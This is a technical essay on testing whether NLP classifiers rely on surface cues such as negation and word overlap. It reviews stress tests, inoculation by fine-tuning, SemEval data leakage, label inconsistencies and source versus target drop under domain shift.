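Noghabaei (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Negation Artifacts using Data Augmentation*, trained ELECTRA-small, a model with 14 million parameters, on a natural language inference dataset called SNLI. Other researchers have appended negated phrases to inference items, but Noghabaei selected existing items that contained "not" or "n't". These made up 3,620 of the 10,000 validation items. Accuracy was 91.4% overall and 78.2% on the selected items, so on the other 6,380 it must have been

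(0.914 − 0.362 × 0.782) / 0.638 = 0.989

or 98.9%. This is implausibly high. Much larger models score only a little above 90% on SNLI as a whole, and annotators disagreed about many of its labels. Even a perfect score on the other items would have given an overall accuracy of just 92.1%.

Noghabaei then added negated examples to the training data, some written by hand and others generated automatically, and concluded that this improved accuracy on negation without harming overall performance. The same calculation gives a different picture:

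| Training data | Overall | With a cue | Rest (calculated) | Errors with a cue | Errors on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 78.2% | 98.9% | 789 | 71 |
| With handwritten examples | 91.2% | 85.6% | 94.4% | 521 | 359 |
| With generated examples | 91.0% | 88.9% | 92.2% | 402 | 498 |

If the published figures are right, the generated examples removed 387 errors on items with a cue and added 427 on items without one. That would be a serious side effect, and the overall score would hide it because it barely changed. But it is at least as likely that the figures don't all refer to the same items. Noghabaei also added the handwritten examples to the validation set, so the scores before and after may come from different data.

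The subset is also suspiciously large. SNLI is based on photo captions, which seldom mention what is absent, yet 36% of the items supposedly contain "not" or "n't". If the filter matched "not" inside longer words, it would also have selected every item containing "another".

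## Testing whether a classifier relies on surface cues

Suppose a sentiment classifier for restaurant reviews labels 90% of all test instances correctly but only 70% of those with a negation cue. The classifier may treat "not" as a sign of a negative opinion. But the training data may also have contained too few such sentences, some of the labels may be doubtful, or the sentences may be harder to understand. All four causes could produce this score, and a developer would respond to each differently.

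Examining the classifier's wrong answers is a useful first check because it takes almost no extra work. A classifier that takes "not" as a sign of a negative opinion should mislabel many positive instances as negative but do well on the negative ones. If its errors are spread across all labels, reliance on "not" is a less likely cause. Other checks require new labels, edited texts or more training.

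| Suspected cause | Further test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on a cue | Add or remove the cue without changing the correct label | The output changes with the cue |
| Too few training examples | Train on some texts of this kind and test on others | The score rises, even on texts with different wording |
| Doubtful labels | Ask several people to label the texts again | They disagree with each other or with the original labels |
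| Harder texts | Run all three other tests | People agree on the labels, but neither edits nor extra training make much difference |

### Appending a phrase

Researchers developed many of these tests for natural language inference, in which a classifier receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For the main datasets, crowdworkers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) points out that workers tended to save time by negating the premise to write a contradiction, so "not" became a surface cue for that label. Similarly, having many words in common with the premise became a cue for entailment.

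In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) began with 100 errors that a leading model made on MultiNLI, a dataset with premises from many genres. They attributed 29% of the errors to word overlap and 13% to negation. Another 12% required world knowledge, 6% were ambiguous even for people, and 26% had no obvious cause. These shares are only judgements about why the model failed, since it can misclassify an example containing "not" for another reason.

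They then wrote programs to build a large test set for each of several suspected causes. For negation, they appended "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The phrase is always true, so it can't change the correct label, but it contains "not". For word overlap, they appended "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which makes it less similar to the premise. For length, they appended "and true is true" five times to the premise. The table gives the accuracy of six models in percent. Where a test has a version with items from the same genres as the training data, the table uses that version. Guessing gives about 33%.

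| Test | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Original items | 70.5 | 63.5–74.2 |
| One spelling error | 61.6 | 51.1–68.3 |
| "And true is true" in the hypothesis | 53.3 | 47.2–58.3 |
| "And true is true" five times in the premise | 52.8 | 48.0–63.7 |
| "And false is not true" in the hypothesis | 47.2 | 39.5–52.4 |
| Simple arithmetic | 28.7 | 21.2–31.3 |
| One word replaced by its antonym | 16.2 | 6.3–36.4 |

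The negation phrase lowered accuracy by 23 points, but the negation cue was probably not the main reason. If the models had taken "not" as a sign of contradiction, they would have mislabelled more pairs as contradictions, but Naik and colleagues found that they mislabelled more pairs as neutral instead. The phrase without "not" also lowered accuracy by 17 points, so "not" and any other difference between the two phrases account for only about six points.

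The antonym test gives stronger evidence that models rely on a cue. One of its pairs is "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". The sentences in each pair share nearly all their words, but the correct label is always "contradiction". Five of the six models scored far below chance, and the sixth scored only slightly above it. On average, 86% of the models' errors were "entailment", the label a model would choose if it relied on word overlap.

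Other causes contributed. Of the antonym pairs that both the best and the worst model recognised, 90% appeared in contradictions in the training data, compared with 57% of the pairs that both missed. Some labels were also doubtful, but too few to explain an average accuracy of 16%. In a sample of 100 items, at least two of three annotators agreed with the label "contradiction" for 86.

### What else the phrase changes

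He and colleagues object that appended phrases break the link between a cue and a label but also make the input unlike anything in the training data, because people don't normally end a sentence with "and false is not true". A classifier may fail for that reason alone.

As evidence, they trained a classifier on little more than the suspected cues: which words the two sentences share, how large the overlap is, whether the hypothesis contains "not" or "n't", and how much the sentences differ in length. If the phrases tested reliance on these cues, this classifier should have done very badly. But its performance fell only moderately, and it handled entailment much better than BERT did. The table gives F1 for each label on the negation test, in percent.

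| Classifier | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-based | 37.5 | 45.0 | 57.3 |
| BERT | 2.4 | 81.1 | 56.5 |

BERT recognised almost no entailment, yet its F1 for contradiction remained high. It must have labelled the entailed pairs neutral, because labelling many of them as contradictions would have sharply lowered its precision for that label. This could be a reasonable pattern learned from ordinary data, where a hypothesis that adds something the premise doesn't mention is often neutral.

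HANS, another set of constructed sentence pairs, is a better test of reliance on word overlap. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On the pairs without entailment, the cue-based classifier had an F1 of zero on all three parts of HANS, and BERT had an F1 between 0.4% and 11.9%. Both tended to label these pairs as entailment, as a classifier that relies on word overlap would.

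One way to check any test for reliance on a surface cue is to run it on a classifier that uses only that cue, which should fail. For restaurant reviews, that could be the one-word classifier. If it passed a test for reliance on "terrible", the test would be measuring something else.

Naik and colleagues also asked people to label some of the altered pairs. Their labels matched the intended ones for 91% of the word-overlap items and 85% of the length items, so the phrases don't make the correct answer very unclear. This doesn't answer the objection, because people know they can ignore a pointless remark and a classifier may never have had to learn to do so.

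### Selecting items on which the cue misleads

Researchers can avoid odd phrases by looking for ordinary sentences in which the cue suggests the wrong label. In *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, Zhou and Bansal (2020) did this with five words that often accompany contradictions in MultiNLI: "not", "no", "any", "never" and "anything". They selected pairs with one of these words in the hypothesis and no negation in the premise. For "not", a weaker cue than the other four, they also required high word overlap.

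Most of the selected pairs were contradictions, so the researchers moved some other pairs out of the training data to get 550 contradictions and 550 non-contradictions. The cue helps a classifier on the contradictions but misleads it on the rest. The researchers also made a test with appended phrases for all five words, such as "and false is never true".

The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of an LSTM and BERT before and after 500 examples with appended phrases were added to the training data. The first group's accuracies follow from the overall accuracy because the two groups are the same size.

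| Model | Selected, cue helps (calculated) | Selected, cue misleads | Appended phrase, cue misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3 | 45.7 | 38.7 |
| LSTM with 500 examples | 96.3 | 45.7 | 65.8 |
| BERT | 97.2 | 71.2 | 41.9 |
| BERT with 500 examples | 96.7 | 71.9 | 81.9 |

On the selected items, accuracy is 50 points lower for the LSTM and 26 points lower for BERT when the cue misleads. Part of this gap may arise because the group with misleading cues mixes entailed and neutral pairs, which models also confuse with each other. Comparing accuracy on this group with accuracy on entailed and neutral pairs that contain none of the five words would show how much.

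The extra training examples recovered most of the accuracy lost to the appended phrases but barely helped on the selected misleading items. Even with 50,000 such examples, accuracy on those items rose only to 47.1% for the LSTM and 71.5% for BERT. The models got better at handling the phrases, but their handling of "not" or "never" in ordinary sentences hardly changed.

Selected items have weaknesses of their own. Zhou and Bansal took the 550 entailed and 550 non-entailed MultiNLI pairs with the highest word overlap. BERT was right on 87.0% of the non-entailed pairs, where overlap misleads, compared with 82.3% of MultiNLI as a whole. On HANS, however, it almost always answered "entailment". One possible reason for the difference is that a crowdworker who wanted to contradict a premise while keeping its wording would often just add "not", which gives the classifier a second cue that points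 to the right answer.

BERT classified only 6.5% of the entailed pairs correctly when "and true is true" was appended. Zhou and Bansal interpret this as a sign that BERT still relies on word overlap, but the unfamiliar phrase itself could have caused the errors. The test also checks only whether lower overlap makes BERT miss an entailment. Testing whether high overlap makes BERT wrongly predict entailment requires sentences like those in HANS, with high overlap and no other cue to the answer.

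### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Neither kind of test shows whether a classifier could learn to do better. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to find out. They first train a model on the original data and score it on the original test set and the stress test. They then continue training it on a small number of stress items (at most 1,000 in their experiments) and stop once accuracy on the original development data no longer improves. Finally, they score the model on both test sets again, using stress items that were not used in training.

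| Result after the extra training | Liu and colleagues' interpretation | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|
| The stress score rises and the original score holds | The original training data lacked variety | Negation phrase, word-overlap phrase |
| Neither score changes much | The model has a more fundamental weakness | Spelling errors, long premises |
| The original score falls | The stress items reward different patterns from the original data | Arithmetic, misleading sentences in reading comprehension |

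For the negation and word-overlap phrases, ESIM, one of the two inference models, needed only 100 examples to close more than 90% of the gap between the two test sets. MultiNLI's training set is more than 3,000 times that size. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models failed these tests because the training data had gaps that were easy to fill, rather than because the models were unable to understand the sentences.

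This conclusion goes too far, since a model could get the same result by learning to ignore one phrase. Naik and colleagues retrained a simple network after adding a copy of every training item with "and false is not true" at the end. Its accuracy on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%. When they changed the phrase to "green is not red", it scored 49.0%. Zhou and Bansal's 500 examples also did not help with ordinary sentences, and BERT improved greatly on ARTS even when it could not use the aspect. Inoculation therefore needs a third test set that poses the same difficulty in different words.

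Spelling errors remained a problem after the extra training, even for a version of ESIM that also takes individual letters as input. The long premises are a less convincing example of a model weakness, because ESIM's accuracy on them was only 2.5% below its original score before that training. A score can also stay unchanged for reasons other than a weakness of the model. If the labels of the stress items are wrong or arbitrary, the model has nothing consistent to learn, so researchers should have people check the labels first. A thousand examples may also be too few for a difficult skill. An aspect-blind classifier would be a clearer case of a fundamental weakness, because no amount of training can raise its accuracy on conflicting opinions above its ceiling.

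In the arithmetic test, one premise says that Tim has 350 pounds of cement, and the hypothesis that he has less than 750 pounds. ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples but did substantially worse on the original data. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few items. Liu and colleagues found that three rules are enough to label 82% of the test correctly:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction".
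2. If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral".
3. If only the premise contains one, answer "entailment".

None of the rules uses a number. The program that generated the items created new surface cues that don't hold in ordinary text.

The reading comprehension test had a similar flaw, because the misleading sentence added to each passage always came at the end. After training on 400 examples, one model closed more than 60% of the gap but lost 7% on the original test. It had probably learned to ignore the last sentence, which in an ordinary passage may contain the answer.

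Losses on the original data also occur in other tasks. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) describes a model that draws inferences from tables and was inoculated with 100 to 300 edited items. The model improved on difficult edited items but got worse on the original test sets.

The method also requires a reasonably even mix of labels. Liu and colleagues left out the antonym test, in which every answer is "contradiction", because a model would learn to always give that answer. The restaurant negation data have a milder version of this problem. About half of the instances in these data are negative, compared with only 22% of the pooled test data, so the extra training might lead a classifier to answer "negative" more often. Before drawing conclusions, a researcher should make sure the extra training items have the same proportion of each label as the original data.

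### Paired edits with recent models

Edits require no further training, so researchers can also use them to test commercial models they can't retrain. Language models can now write such edits cheaply for thousands of items. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) combines paired edits with items on which the cue points to the wrong label, though it tests BERT and RoBERTa rather than commercial models.

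In one method, a language model reads training items without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that checks a text for the pattern. Researchers keep the patterns that often occur with a particular label. They then test whether the classifier gives that label to items that contain the pattern but have a different correct label more often than it does when the pattern is absent.

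If it does, GPT-4o removes the pattern with the smallest possible edit, and a second model checks that the correct label hasn't changed. The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if the edits significantly lower the probability of the associated label.

Of ten patterns tested from MultiNLI, including several forms of word overlap and negation in the hypothesis, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. A hypothesis with "never" or "no" after a premise with "always" or "every" had about ten times the usual odds of being a contradiction, but neither model relied on that pattern. Finding a strong cue in the training data is therefore a reason to test whether a classifier uses it, but does not show that it does.

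For sentiment, Ravuru and Srivastava could test 13 words or patterns on film reviews, and BERT relied on none of them. On average, the edits changed the probability of the associated label by less than one percentage point. The researchers had expected this, because sentiment words express what the label describes. BERT has also learned many such words, so it can still classify a review without "terrible" if the review contains "dreadful". However, unlike the edits in ARTS, these don't test whether BERT applies "terrible" to the wrong aspect.

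The edits are not perfectly controlled. The researchers checked 100 edits by hand and found that 94 kept the correct label. An edit can also change a sentence's style or length along with the pattern. When a text contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured effect may overstate the influence of any single pattern.

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models, including Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on new inference items. The premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, so the models can't have seen the items in training. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses. These two models imitated the style of MultiNLI for 168 items, and for 148 they followed instructions to avoid its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

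The researchers then deleted words that a person would need to work out the answer. To compare models, they calculated how much of its advantage over guessing each one kept:

R = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (accuracy before deletion − chance)

With three labels, a model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 60% keeps 47% of its advantage over chance. The table gives the range across models, in percent. The last row leaves out Grok 4.7, which was not tested this way.

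| | MultiNLI style | Without the usual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on complete items | 98–100 | 93–98 |
| Advantage kept without nouns | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| Advantage kept with only nouns and verbs | 42–59 | 62–74 |

When nouns were deleted, every model did better on the MultiNLI-style items, which still contained words like "not" and "never", than on the items written without the usual cues. When those words were deleted too, each of the seven models tested did better on the items written without the usual cues. All eight models can evidently use surface cues, but they don't need them, because they also get at least 93% of the complete items right when the usual cues are missing. A model could therefore score high on ordinary MultiNLI items with or without relying on surface cues.

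The comparison is inexact because a single volunteer labelled most of the items and the hypotheses without the usual cues are longer. Deleting words also biases some models towards one answer, much as appended phrases biased BERT towards "neutral". On MultiNLI itself, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer for 87% of the items without nouns, compared with 52% of the complete ones. By raw accuracy, it kept only 22% of its advantage. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this bias by subtracting each label's average score before choosing the highest, which raised the figure to 49%. Researchers can apply the same correction to other edited test sets if the model reports a score for each label.

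Adding a cue can have an even larger effect than removing one. *PragMatch* (2026) tests models that judge whether the caption of an image is sarcastic. LLaVA-v1.6-7B, a small open model, was 85.9% accurate on images with unrelated captions, which are not sarcastic. Its accuracy fell to as low as 9.4% when the researchers inserted a few words of text into the images. The added text did not change the caption's relation to the image or the correct label.

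### What a pass proves

A classifier that keeps giving the right answer when a cue changes does not depend on that cue in the texts tested, but it may not be using their meaning either. Two of the models in *PragMatch* labelled nearly every input "not sarcastic", so an added cue was unlikely to change their answers. A test should therefore also include edits that change the correct label. A sentiment classifier should keep its label when "not" appears in a remark about the car park, and switch when "The soup was good" becomes "The soup was not good".

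Passing a test for one cue is also weak evidence about a classifier's reliance on others. *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures* (Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues, 2020) compared methods for making BERT less reliant on a particular cue. One method gives less weight to training items that a classifier can solve from word overlap alone. It raised BERT's average accuracy across the three parts of HANS from 57% to 69%. But on MultiNLI items that a classifier can't solve from the hypothesis alone, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 73.2%, a loss that testing only on HANS would have missed.

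Checking the training data won't reveal every surface cue a classifier relies on. Moosavi and colleagues trained BERT on SWAG, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a scene from four options. A classifier using only word overlap scored 26%, about the same as guessing, so overlap was almost no help in choosing the right option. BERT scored 81.1%. They then replaced one wrong option with a new one that repeated most of the first sentence with words swapped, such as "a key holds up someone" after "Someone holds up a key". BERT's accuracy dropped to 27.7%. It was 18.3% when the new option used antonyms instead of swapped words, and 7.9% when it used changed names.

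Two models that give the same answers may use different evidence. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained several models on the same questions about images while penalising them for responding to the same features. Three of these models gave identical answers to most of the training and validation questions but relied on different parts of the images. Two restaurant-review classifiers could also pass every test for "not" and "terrible" using different evidence. One might have learned to connect each opinion with its aspect, while the other associates "waited" with complaints and will mislabel "The waiter waited on us beautifully".

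## Pooling and comparing datasets

A single dataset rarely has enough difficult texts for a useful split. Even the four SemEval test sets together have only 77 instances that meet Xia and colleagues' negation rule. Researchers therefore pool several datasets, or train a classifier on one and test it on another. In both cases, a difference between datasets can be mistaken for an effect of length, conflicting polarity or negation. Pooling can also put test sentences into the training data.

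### Leakage in the SemEval data

Leakage is the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in the training data. A classifier can then label those items correctly because it has memorized their labels, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence of how it will handle new texts.

The 2015 and 2016 SemEval restaurant datasets overlap because Pontiki and colleagues reused all the 2015 reviews, with minor corrections, as training data for 2016. The class counts that Xia and colleagues give for the official datasets are almost exactly what this reuse would produce.

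| Restaurant data | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 training | 963 | 36 | 280 | 1,279 |
| 2015 test | 353 | 37 | 207 | 597 |
| Sum of the two | 1,316 | 73 | 487 | 1,876 |
| 2016 training | 1,319 | 72 | 489 | 1,880 |

The numbers of sentences match perfectly: 1,315 for training and 685 for testing in 2015, and 2,000 for training in 2016.

Each year's data are safe to use alone, since the organisers collected new reviews for the 2016 test. Combining all the training sets and all the test sets, as Xia and colleagues did for their splits, leaks test data into training. The 597 instances of the 2015 test set, a fifth of the 3,005 pooled test instances, also appear in the training pool. The 1,279 instances of the 2015 training set appear there twice, which doubles their weight.

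Xia and colleagues do not report removing duplicates, but they seem to have left out some test instances. Their accuracies for individual training runs are consistent with 542 instances in the 2015 test set instead of 597, and 611 in the 2016 test set instead of 650. The two 2014 test sets are each short by only three instances. The gap is probably larger in the later data because one term can have several labels there. In an example from *SemEval-2015 Task 12*, "The food was delicious but do not come here on an empty stomach", the term "food" is positive for quality and negative for portion size. A model that receives only the sentence and the term would get the same input twice with opposite labels.

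If Xia and colleagues merged or dropped such repeats, that would also explain why their accuracies on the three splits are consistent with fewer instances than their class counts add up to. But the 2015 test sentences would still be in the training pool.

The published scores don't show how much the leak raised them. To measure this, a researcher could train the model with and without the leaked instances and compare results on the 2015 test set, subtracting the change on the other three test sets to account for the smaller amount of training data. The leak probably matters less for comparing the model with and without DepthGRU, since both versions had the same chance to memorise the leaked instances, though any sentence that both memorised can't show which version classifies new sentences better.

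One easy way to avoid this leak is to leave out the 2016 training set, which keeps all 3,005 test instances and leaves 7,215 for training. Another is to leave out both 2015 sets, which keeps more training instances (7,816) but cuts the test instances to 2,408. Movahedi, Ghadery and colleagues (2019) did not use the 2015 data in *Aspect Category Detection via Topic-Attention Network* because the 2016 data already contained them.

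Xue and Li merged three years of restaurant reviews and report removing duplicates. Their merged test set has 2,426 instances, more than the 2014 and 2016 test sets could supply, so it must include reviews from the 2015 test set. The merged training and test sets are therefore free of overlap only if Xue and Li deleted the training copies of those reviews, and they don't say which copies they deleted. If they removed duplicates only within each set, the same reviews would remain in both.

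It is still worth searching for identical sentences after either fix. The 2014 training sentences and MAMS come from the same collection of New York restaurant reviews, and *Aspect Based Sentiment Analysis into the Wild* (Brun and Nikoulina, 2018) reports that the 2016 data do too, so some sentences could be in more than one dataset. The search should ignore capital letters and punctuation and also list close matches, because an exact comparison would miss some copies that the organisers corrected.

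### When a length effect is a laptop effect

Pooled datasets also differ in difficulty. The table gives the share of neutral examples in each SemEval test set and the accuracy of Xia and colleagues' model when they trained it on that dataset alone.

| Test set | Instances | Neutral | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops 2014 | 638 | 26.5% | 84.41% |
| Restaurants 2014 | 1,120 | 17.5% | 89.76% |
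| Restaurants 2015 | 597 | 6.2% | 89.18% |
| Restaurants 2016 | 650 | 4.9% | 94.87% |

Laptop reviews have more neutral instances because, as Pontiki and colleagues noted in 2014, reviewers often mention a feature without judging it, as in "the latest version does not have a disc drive". Before length or negation had any effect, accuracy might be about 84% on a split of only laptop sentences and about 95% on a split of only 2016 restaurant sentences.

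Suppose a classifier labels 92% of restaurant instances and 82% of laptop instances correctly, however long the sentence is. If laptop reviewers write longer sentences, the pooled scores could look like this:

| | Restaurant instances | Laptop instances | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentences | 900 | 100 | 828 + 82 | 91% |
| Long sentences | 50 | 50 | 46 + 41 | 87% |

Accuracy is four points lower on long sentences, although length makes no difference within either kind of review. This is a composition effect, which means the averages differ because the long and short groups contain different proportions of each kind of review. A composition effect can also hide a real effect of length. If most of the long sentences came from the easier kind of review, a classifier that struggled with length might score the same on long and short sentences.

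The simplest remedy is to report results separately for each source. If a single figure is necessary, a researcher can give each source the same weight in both groups:

adjusted accuracy = sum over sources of (share of the source in the comparison group × accuracy on that source in the split)

For the long sentences above, this gives 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 82%, or 91%, and the apparent effect disappears. Another option is to select the longest tenth of each source instead of the longest tenth of the pool. Laptop sentences then can't dominate the split just because they are longer, though the length cutoff will differ slightly between sources.

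Xia and colleagues set one length threshold for the whole pool and do not report how many sentences each dataset contributed. Their accuracy on the long split, about 83%, is close to their result for laptops, so a breakdown by source would be especially useful for that split. A breakdown would be less informative for the negation split, which has only 77 instances from four sources, an average of about 19 each.

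### The same label with different meanings

Datasets with the same label names can have different labelling rules. In the SemEval data, "neutral" meant no opinion in 2014 but a lukewarm opinion in 2015 and 2016. Of the 434 neutral instances in the pooled test data, 365 come from 2014 and 69 from the later years. The pooled F1 score for "neutral" therefore mostly measures how well a classifier recognises the absence of an opinion, and a classifier that never recognised a lukewarm opinion could still score well.

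Opinions that both praise and criticise the same aspect cause more trouble. Pontiki and colleagues give the example "Certainly not the best sushi in New York, however, it is always fresh", which gets the label "conflict" under the 2014 rules. A year later the organisers dropped that label and told annotators to choose the dominant sentiment, so "The OS takes some getting used to but the learning curve is so worth ..." was labelled positive.

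For *GERestaurant*, Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues (2024) labelled German restaurant reviews from Tripadvisor under rules modelled on SemEval's. They kept the "conflict" label during annotation, then deleted the 42 sentences that had it.

| Data | Meaning of "neutral" | Praise and criticism of one aspect |
|---|---|---|
| SemEval 2014 | No opinion | "Conflict" |
| SemEval 2015 and 2016 | Mild opinion | The dominant sentiment |
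| Xue and Li's merged data | No opinion, mild opinion or mixed opinion | "Neutral" for 2014 |
| GERestaurant | Mild opinion | Sentence deleted |

Deleting the "conflict" instances removes only 30 of the 1,788 labelled terms in the two 2014 test sets, and Xia and colleagues' totals show that they left these out. But a stress test should contain such items. The sushi sentence, for example, has a negation, a contrast and two opposed judgements.

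Xue and Li changed "conflict" labels to "neutral", which keeps the sentences but changes what the neutral label means. The 2014 test data for aspect categories has 94 neutral labels and 52 "conflict" labels, so after the change more than a third of the neutral labels stand for mixed opinions. A classifier could find both the praise and the blame in such a sentence and be marked wrong for not calling it neutral.

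The amount of text the annotators saw also differs. In 2014 they labelled isolated sentences, but from 2015 they had the whole review and used it. The organisers give the example "I was so happy with my new Mac." In the next sentences, the reviewer says that the hard drive failed after two months, so the label is negative. A classifier that receives only the first sentence lacks this context, and someone reading its errors might attribute the mistake to a failure to detect sarcasm. For pooled data, a researcher should check whether people can still give the official label when they see only the text the classifier receives.

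A dataset's creators may even choose the share of each label. Hellwig and colleagues sampled equal numbers of sentences from reviews at each star rating, from one to five, to balance the sentiments. As a result, 42% of their labels are negative, compared with 22% in the pooled SemEval test data. Comparing raw accuracy between these datasets would partly measure that sampling decision.

### Who did the labelling

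Two datasets can have identical labelling rules but differ in how carefully people applied them. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers, students, the language model Gemma 3 and an expert label the same 1,000 training sentences from GERestaurant. They combined the labels of the first three groups by majority vote. They trained models on each version and tested them on 924 sentences that two experts had relabelled.

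There were two tasks. In the simpler one, annotators chose the aspect categories in a sentence and the sentiment towards each. In the harder one, they also marked the words that named the aspect. The table gives the agreement within each group and the F1 score of a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model, both in percent. The expert worked alone and so has no agreement figure.

| Annotators | Agreement, simpler task | Agreement, harder task | Model, simpler task | Model, harder task |
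|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 78.95 | 32.38 | 85.64 | 65.46 |
| Students | 63.38 | 50.50 | 85.71 | 69.33 |
| Gemma 3 | 97.20 | 90.22 | 84.85 | 66.24 |
| Expert | – | – | 86.39 | 71.47 |

On the simpler task, the source of the training labels made a difference of less than two points. The students' low agreement came largely from two of them who misread the instructions and marked every category that a sentence didn't mention as neutral. A majority vote of three can correct for one such annotator, which probably explains why the model trained on the students' labels did so well. On the harder task, training on the expert's labels gave a score six points higher than training on the crowdworkers' labels.

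High agreement between labels was a poor indicator of their quality. Gemma 3's labels agreed across five runs far more than different people's labels did, yet the model trained on Gemma 3's labels had the lowest score on the simpler task. Repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which a majority vote can't remove.

Labelling errors do more damage in a test set, because each one makes a correct answer count as wrong. The two experts who prepared the test sentences agreed on only 87% of them for the simpler task before discussing their differences. Long or mixed sentences may well cause more disagreement than short ones. If so, a split made of such sentences will show a drop in accuracy that the classifier didn't cause. A researcher can check this by having the same people relabel equally large samples from the split and from the rest of the data, without telling them which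 is which.

### Test sets that a language model may have read

Language models first learn from very large text collections, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. If those collections included a public test set, the test data has leaked before a researcher chooses any training data. Donhauser and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out for restaurant reviews, because these reviews are such a common benchmark, and they did not test for it.

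The SemEval data, including the test set, could easily have entered pretraining collections. The organisers' licence forbids redistribution, but copies exist elsewhere. Xue and Li, for instance, put their data on GitHub. Research papers also quote individual sentences with their labels. None of this shows that any particular model saw the test data.

A model trained only on the original reviews, which contain the test sentences but not their labels, may have just a slight advantage. One trained on the annotated files could reproduce the labels from memory. GPT-4o scored 87% on the 2014 restaurant reviews, so it did not reproduce all the official labels, though it may have memorized some of them.

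A researcher can test for memorisation by giving a model the first half of a test sentence and prompting it to continue. An exact continuation of a long, unusual sentence is strong evidence that the model was trained on it, but completing "The food was" with "great" shows nothing. If the model also reproduces the annotations in the original file's format, it was probably trained on the labels too. Failure to reproduce a sentence is weaker evidence that it was absent from the training data, since training on a sentence may affect how a model classifies it even if the model can't reproduce it.

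Newly written reviews avoid contamination, but they bring new topics, new writers and often new annotators. A lower score on them could therefore have several causes besides contamination of the old reviews. Running an older classifier, trained only on the SemEval training set, on both the old and new reviews can help narrow these down. If its accuracy falls as much as the language model's, the new reviews are probably just harder.

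### Two ways to measure a drop

Even when contamination is not an issue, a classifier may score lower on a new dataset than on the old one because the new dataset is harder. Suppose a classifier trained on dataset A scores 90% on A and 78% on B, while a classifier trained on B scores 80% on B. Training on A instead of B then accounts for only two of the 12 points lost, and the other ten reflect the difficulty of B.

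Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, give these two losses separate names. Write acc(A→B) for the score of a model trained on A and tested on B. Then

source drop = acc(A→A) − acc(A→B) = 90 − 78 = 12

target drop = acc(B→B) − acc(A→B) = 80 − 78 = 2

The source drop equals the target drop plus acc(A→A) − acc(B→B). This difference is how much harder B is than A for models trained and tested on the same dataset. The signs of the two drops give four possible results.

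| Source drop | Target drop | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | The model does worse than on its own data, and training on B would help |
| Positive | Negative | B is harder, but the model transfers well |
| Negative | Positive | B is easier, which hides a failure to transfer |
| Negative | Negative | The model does better on B than either comparison would suggest |

The third case is easy to miss because the score goes up. The 2015 hotel test may be an example. One team's model scored ten points higher on hotels than on restaurants. There were no hotel training data, so nobody could check whether a model trained on hotels would have scored even higher.

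The source drop and the target drop have the same average when researchers test in both directions. Suppose the classifier trained on B scores 86% on A. Its source drop is 80 − 86 = −6 and its target drop is 90 − 86 = 4. The drops from A to B were 12 and 2, so the source drops average (12 − 6)/2 = 3 and the target drops average (2 + 4)/2 = 3. A stress test usually goes only from ordinary texts to hard ones, so the source drop tends to exaggerate the problem.

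### What the two drops show in practice

Calderon and colleagues measured both drops on seven language tasks, with 21 models and more than 14,000 combinations of training and test data. They gave every domain within a task the same amount of training data. Otherwise, a model trained on B might do badly only because B is small. The table gives RoBERTa-large's results on three of the tasks, in percent and percentage points.

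| Task | Same domain | Different domain | Largest source drop | Largest target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of whole reviews | 95.76 | 92.79 | 13.92 | 19.82 |
| Natural language inference | 89.29 | 87.81 | 4.83 | 2.89 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 73.31 | 49.42 | 35.28 | 32.41 |

The aspect-based data combine the SemEval reviews with MAMS and reviews of devices and services. Training on one of these domains and testing on another lowered performance by almost 24 points on average. The drop could exceed 30 points in both directions, so harder target data can't fully explain it.

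GPT-4 showed a different pattern with four examples in the prompt as its training data, taken from either the test domain or another one. On a smaller set of three domains, its source drop for aspect-based sentiment reached 28.9 points, but its target drop was never more than 6.9. Most of its apparent loss came from moving to a domain where it did worse even with examples from that domain. On average, it scored 51.0% with examples from the test domain and 47.9% with examples from another. The best fine-tuned model fell from 74.4% to 47.2%, losing its large advantage over GPT-4. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so these scores are dated, but the reason for measuring both drops still applies.

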